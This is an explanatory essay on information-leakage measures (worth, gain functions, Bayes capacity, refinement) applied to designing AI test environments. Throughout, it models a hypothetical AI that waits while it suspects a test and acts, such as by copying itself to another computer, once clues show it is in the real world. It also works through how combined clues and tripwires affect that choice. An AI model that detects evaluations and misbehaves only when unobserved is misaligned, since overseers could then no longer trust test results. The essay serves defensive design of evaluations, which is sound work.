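Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, divide a secret into fields, such as a patient's name, age and smoking habits. They give every combination of fields a number called its *worth*, which can represent what an adversary gains by learning those fields or the damage their disclosure causes. Worth can't be negative, and adding a field to a combination can't lower the combination's worth.

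One of their examples is a bank record with a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit phone number. Each number holds about 33 bits, but a thief can do far more damage with the PIN, so they assign it a higher worth. Similarly, one bit in a virtual world could reveal whether a tripwire monitors the network, or only whether the builders' office has a blue door.

The number of bits can also differ when the harm is the same. A house number, street name and postcode take up 129 bits if every string of characters is equally likely, while GPS coordinates for the same house take up 69. This example is weaker than the PIN example because a better prior removes the difference. If an observer considers 100 million houses equally likely, the address leaks about 26.6 bits in either format. A better prior doesn't help with the bank record, because a thief who knows neither number learns 33 bits from either one.

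Two pieces of information can also be harmless separately but decisive together. An encrypted file and its key, for example, are each nearly useless without the other. Builders can assign such a pair a much higher value than the sum of their separate values.

Worth can also reflect what an adversary could infer. If a postcode, date of birth and gender together identify a person 60% of the time, they should be worth at least 60% as much as the person's identity. Alvim and colleagues calculate the worth of an RSA public key by dividing the worth of the private key by the amount of computation needed to derive it from the public key, so the public key has a low worth.

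Leakage can be calculated from worth in several ways, depending on how cautious the adversary is. A bold adversary targets the combination whose worth multiplied by the probability of a correct guess is largest. In the running example, suppose the hardware type is worth 10, the operator 10, and both together 30. Before a clock reading, the best target is the hardware, at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Afterwards it is still the hardware, at 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 0.175 × 30 = 5.25 for the pair. An adversary that acts only on what it knows for certain gains nothing, because the clock never makes it certain of anything.

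Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider prove that the usual measures (Shannon entropy, guessing entropy and the chance of a correct guess) are special cases of this approach that implicitly assign worth only to the complete secret.

However, a field has the same worth whatever its value. The question "Is this a test?" gets a single worth, although an AI might do nothing if the answer is yes and cause a great deal of harm if it is no.

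### Leaks that enable an attack

In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei start from what an attacker can do. Some banks identify customers on the phone by their mother's maiden name. In one version of their example, a customer publishes her grandmother's maiden name on her blog, and in the other, her mother's. Each maiden name is one of two possibilities. The attacker can read the blog and then has one attempt to get into the account.

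If the two possible names are equally likely, each post leaks 1 bit and violates noninterference. But someone who reads the grandmother's name still doesn't know which name to give the bank, while someone who reads the mother's name is sure to get in. Only the bank's use of the names makes one post dangerous and the other harmless.

Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system *effectively secure* if the attacker has no strategy that is certain to defeat the system's goal. To find out whether a leak enables an attack, they compare the system with an idealized version in which the attacker can take the same actions but can distinguish fewer observations. The idealized version merges just enough observations to achieve noninterference. They prove that exactly one such version always exists, and their algorithm finds it in time polynomial in the size of the model.

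The leak matters if the attacker has a winning strategy in the real system but not in the idealized one. If the attacker can win in both, the problem is something other than the leak. For example, if an AI can leave its virtual world through an open network port without knowing anything about the outside, removing clues won't stop it.

This test is too lenient for many purposes because it counts a system as effectively secure unless an attacker is certain to succeed. An attacker who reads the grandmother's name can guess the mother's name and get into the account half the time, yet the system counts as effectively secure. It would still count as secure if a clue raised the attacker's chance to 99%.

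### Acting or waiting

Suppose an AI can either act, for example by copying itself to another computer, or wait. It gains 1 if it acts in the real world. If it acts in a test, it loses 9, perhaps because the builders catch it and retrain it. Waiting is worth 0. If the AI gives probability *p* to being in the real world, its expected gain from acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

The AI acts only if the expected gain from acting is positive, which requires *p*, its probability that it is in the real world, to be above 0.9. It initially considers a test and the real world equally likely, so the expected gain is −4 and it waits.

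The AI then gets a clue that is equally likely to be right in both settings. If the clue is 80% accurate and points to the real world, the AI is 80% sure it is there. Acting would still have an expected gain of −1, so the AI keeps waiting. If the clue is 95% accurate and points to the real world, acting has an expected gain of 0.5. The clue points to the real world half the time, so a 95% accurate clue is worth 0.25 to the AI on average.

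| Accuracy of the clue | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | If the clue points to the real world | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.68 bits | The AI waits | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.85 bits | Acting and waiting are equally good | 0 |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.93 bits | The AI acts | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits | The AI acts | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | The AI acts | 0.5 |

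This AI gains nothing from the first half bit of Shannon leakage and 0.5 from the second. Under the effective security criterion, the 95% clue would count as harmless even though the AI acts on it, because only the perfect clue lets the AI be certain of acting in the real world and never in a test.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worthless. If one action is clearly best, information that barely changes a decision-maker's beliefs won't change what they do. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on the form the information takes. In the form most useful to the decision-maker, even a tiny quantity of information has some value, and each further unit adds no more than the one before. In the least useful form, a small enough quantity is worthless for almost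 any starting belief.

A clue can leak fewer bits than another and still matter more to the AI's choice. Suppose a sign appears in 40% of real-world runs and never in a test. It leaks 0.24 bits by the Shannon measure and 0.49 bits by the min-entropy measure, less than the 80% clue by either measure. But an AI that sees the sign is certain that it is in the real world, so it acts. The sign is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the AI, while the 80% clue is worth nothing.

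Even if the sign appears in only 2% of real-world runs, it is worth 0.01 and leaks about 0.01 bits. A clue that is right 56% of the time leaks about as much but is worthless to this AI. So you can't tell from a model's average accuracy at recognizing tests whether an AI with a 90% threshold would ever act, because the model may be unsure in most cases and certain in a few.

Clues can also gain value in combination. Two independent 80% clues are each worth nothing alone. If both point to the real world, the AI is 94% sure and acts. This happens in 64% of real-world runs and 4% of tests, so the pair is worth

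0.5 × 0.64 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.04 × 9 = 0.14

Builders therefore can't keep a budget by adding up each clue's value to the AI. They could approve a hundred clues that each have zero value on their own and still give the AI all the information it needs. They can safely add up the Shannon leakage of independent clues, which is a practical reason to keep counting bits.

### The reply from capacity

A defender of counting bits can reply that builders don't need to know what the information is worth. By the miracle theorem, an observation multiplies any observer's expected gain by at most the Bayes capacity, as long as no gain is negative. If the capacity is close to 1, no observer can benefit much in relative terms.

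The AI in the example can lose 9, so the theorem doesn't apply to its payoffs as they stand. But adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change which action is best, and adding 9 removes the negative number.

| Action | Real world | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 |

Without a clue, the AI waits and gains 9. With a perfect clue, it acts in the real world and waits in a test, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The ratio is 9.5/9, about 1.06, well below the Bayes capacity of 2. The theorem holds, but the clue changes the AI from never acting to acting every time it is in the real world.

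The ratio is small because the AI now gets 9 for doing nothing, and that number has no practical meaning. If we add 99 to the original payoffs instead of 9, the ratio falls to about 1.005. If we add nothing, the expected gain rises from 0 to 0.5, so the ratio is infinite. The AI behaves the same way in all three versions.

The theorem also limits the size of the increase. With the shifted payoffs, the expected gain can rise by at most 9 times the amount by which the Bayes capacity exceeds 1. For a perfect clue this limit is 9, although the true increase is only 0.5. To guarantee an increase of no more than 0.01, builders would need to keep the min-capacity to about 0.0016 bits.

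Capacity gives a better guarantee about behavior. If the secret is whether this is a test, then whatever the AI wants,

chance of acting in the real world − chance of acting in a test ≤ Bayes capacity − 1

The AI's chance of acting in the real world can exceed its chance of acting in a test by at most the Bayes capacity minus 1. For each observation that leads the AI to act, the real-world probability is at most the column maximum, so it exceeds the test probability by at most the column maximum minus the test entry. Over all columns, these differences add up to the Bayes capacity minus 1, because the test row adds up to 1. With a min-capacity of 0.01 bits, the two chances can differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. This also holds for negative payoffs, because the calculation doesn't use the payoffs.

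Bayes capacity limits how much more often the AI can act in the real world than in tests, but not how much damage it does when it acts. A sign that appears in 2% of real-world runs and never in tests has a Bayes capacity of 1.02, which allows a difference of 2 percentage points. An AI that acts only when it sees the sign would act about 20,000 times in a million real-world runs and never in a test. Builders might tolerate this if the action is writing a rude message, but even one occurrence may be too many if the AI is copying itself to a computer nobody controls.

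### Additive leakage

*Additive leakage* is the observer's expected gain after the observation minus the expected gain before it. For the perfect clue it is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if we add 9 to every payoff, but it changes if we multiply the payoffs. *Multiplicative leakage* is the ratio of the same two quantities. It changes when we add a constant to every payoff, but not when we multiply every payoff by a positive number. If the AI stands to gain 1,000 or lose 9,000, the perfect clue is worth 500 to it.

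Alvim and colleagues interpret additive leakage, when payoffs are in money, as the most an attacker should pay for the observation. An AI might have to take time or risk setting off a tripwire to get a clue. If this lowers its expected payoff by 0.3, the perfect clue is still worth getting but the 95% clue isn't.

Because additive leakage grows with the stakes, it has no maximum unless we limit the payoffs. Alvim and colleagues limit the difference between the best and worst result of each action. If this difference is at most S, then for a given prior

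additive leakage ≤ S × Σ p(y) × ½ Σ |p(x | y) − p(x)|

The inner sum measures how far the observer's beliefs move from the prior, and the outer sum averages this over the observations. For the AI deciding whether to act, S is 10, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 9. The 80% clue always moves its belief by 0.3, so the limit is 10 × 0.3 = 3. The actual value is 0, because the AI has the safe option of waiting. Suppose instead that the AI had to choose between two opposite bets. One gains 5 in the real world and loses 5 in a test, and the other does the reverse. The AI would then gain the full 3 from the clue.

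The paper's cancer test example shows how much the stakes matter. One patient in 125 has cancer. The test is positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 7% of those without. After a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%, so "no cancer" remains the best guess and the min-entropy leakage is zero. With S equal to 1, the additive leakage is at most 0.013. But if the choice of treatment can make a $1 million difference, the test could be worth about $13,000 per patient.

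For one prior and one goal, the additive and multiplicative measures always rank two worlds in the same order, because both compare the expected gain after the observation with the same expected gain before it. But they can disagree about whether a single leak is serious. Alvim and colleagues say that raising a chance of success from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than raising it from 0.4 to 0.7, although both increases are 0.3. They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both measures are large. This rule works for chances of success, which have a natural zero, but it fails for the AI with the shifted payoffs, whose behavior changes completely even though the ratio is only 1.06.

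### Ranking worlds without a number

Builders who can't put a number on harm may still be able to tell which of two worlds is safer. A program that reveals a person's country of birth is at least as safe as one that reveals their state, because anyone who knows the state can work out the country. *Refinement* extends this idea to channels with random results. Channel A is at least as safe as channel B if there is a third channel R that turns the observations of B into those of A:

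p_A(y | x) = Σ p_B(z | x) · r(y | z)

The sum is over the observations *z* of channel B, and r(y | z) is the probability that R turns *z* into *y*.

If such an R exists, A can't benefit any observer more than B does, because someone who sees B can apply R and then do whatever they would have done with A. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, prove the converse, that if no such R exists, A leaks more than B for some prior and some goal. The channels that one can make from B form a convex set, so a flat boundary can separate A from all of them. The direction of that boundary gives the payoffs for a goal at which an observer of A can do better than an observer of B.

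Refinement therefore holds for every prior and every goal, including goals with penalties, which the miracle theorem does not cover. Gonze and colleagues add that if one channel is at least as safe as another in this sense, it is also at least as safe when judged by its most revealing observation.

Builders can choose between some designs without guessing what an AI wants. Rounding a clock's reading or passing it through a fixed filter never makes the world less safe, because the AI could have done the rounding or filtering itself.

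For many pairs of clues, however, neither is safer than the other for every goal the AI might have. The sign that appears in 40% of real-world runs is more useful than the 80% clue to an AI deciding whether to act. But an AI that only wants to guess whether it is in a test is right 80% of the time with the clue and 70% with the sign.

Smith's all-or-nothing program and the program that hides only the last three bits are another unranked pair. In *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) note that the program hiding three bits leaks more to an observer with three guesses, while the all-or-nothing program leaks more if wrong guesses carry a heavy penalty.

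Two worlds can be unranked even if one is at least as good as the other for guessing the secret under every prior. McIver and colleagues give a pair of channels that we can recast as a notice and a lamp. One of three organizations, X, Y or Z, operates a virtual world. The notice names, at random, one of the two organizations that don't operate the world. The lamp is on with probability 2/3 if the operator is X or Y, and with probability 1/4 if it is Z. For guessing the operator, the notice is at least as useful as the lamp under every prior. But suppose an AI considers the three equally likely and only wants to know whether the operator is Z. If it always answers no, it is right two thirds of the time. The notice doesn't improve on this, while the lamp raises its success rate to 69%.

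An AI that cares only about Z is easy to imagine, but the goal that separates two channels may be stranger. McIver and colleagues consider whether a real adversary would ever have such a goal. They answer that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about the adversary, and that in one common case the goal is to guess some property of the secret.

Refinement also doesn't show that the safer of two worlds is safe enough, since both may display their makers' names. It doesn't account for how much computation an inference takes, so it ranks a world that displays an RSA public key as no safer than one that also displays the private key.

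### An AI whose plans are unknown

Measures based on worth or payoffs require someone to choose the numbers in advance, and an AI's plans may be unknown. Small errors in those numbers can change the answer. If the AI loses only 3 by acting in a test, its threshold is 75% instead of 90%, and the 80% clue is enough to make it act. The clue is also enough if the loss is 9 but the AI starts out 70% sure that it is in the real world, because its confidence then rises to just over 90%. Builders who assumed a loss of 9 and even odds would have judged the clue harmless in both cases.

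Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider mention the common criticism that it is difficult to find the right gain function for a given situation. Their own design method adjusts the worth of some facts automatically. A patient's smoking habits, for example, get their worth from what they reveal about lung cancer. But somebody must first assign numbers to the facts that are sensitive in themselves and make an assumption about what the adversary already knows.

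The objection is strongest against estimates of what the AI stands to gain, since builders usually know more about what would harm them. Jamroga and Tabatabaei's approach requires only a list of outcomes to prevent, and it assumes that the attacker wants to bring them about. Builders can use the limit on behavior in a similar way. If an action would cost them H in the real world, the difference between the AI's behavior there and in a test adds at most (Bayes capacity − 1) × H to the expected cost of each run. Builders don't have to know the AI's goal or its prior to calculate this. With a Bayes capacity of 1.02 and a cost of $1 million, the limit is $20,000 per run.

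Both approaches still require the builders to foresee the harmful outcomes and the ways an AI could cause them. A grandmother's maiden name, for example, can become useful to an attacker when a bank starts using it as a security question. Jamroga and Tabatabaei's method also needs a model of every action open to the attacker. An AI more capable than its builders might find an action missing from that model, and the method would then have wrongly classed the leak that enabled it as harmless.

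An unweighted limit on capacity avoids this weakness because it covers facts that nobody has listed. Kurri and colleagues, for example, measure leakage to an adversary whose target is unknown. But such a limit can be wasteful, since builders must work as hard to hide the color of the office door as to hide a tripwire. A limit loose enough to be practical may still allow the single bit that reveals the tripwire.

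If builders overestimate a fact's worth, they spend effort hiding something harmless, but if they underestimate it, they may reveal the one fact an AI was missing. It is therefore safer to use estimates of worth only to tighten protection. Builders could set one capacity limit for everything, then set stricter limits for tripwires, test status and other facts they already know to be dangerous. They wouldn't loosen the general limit for a fact just because they thought it was worth little.
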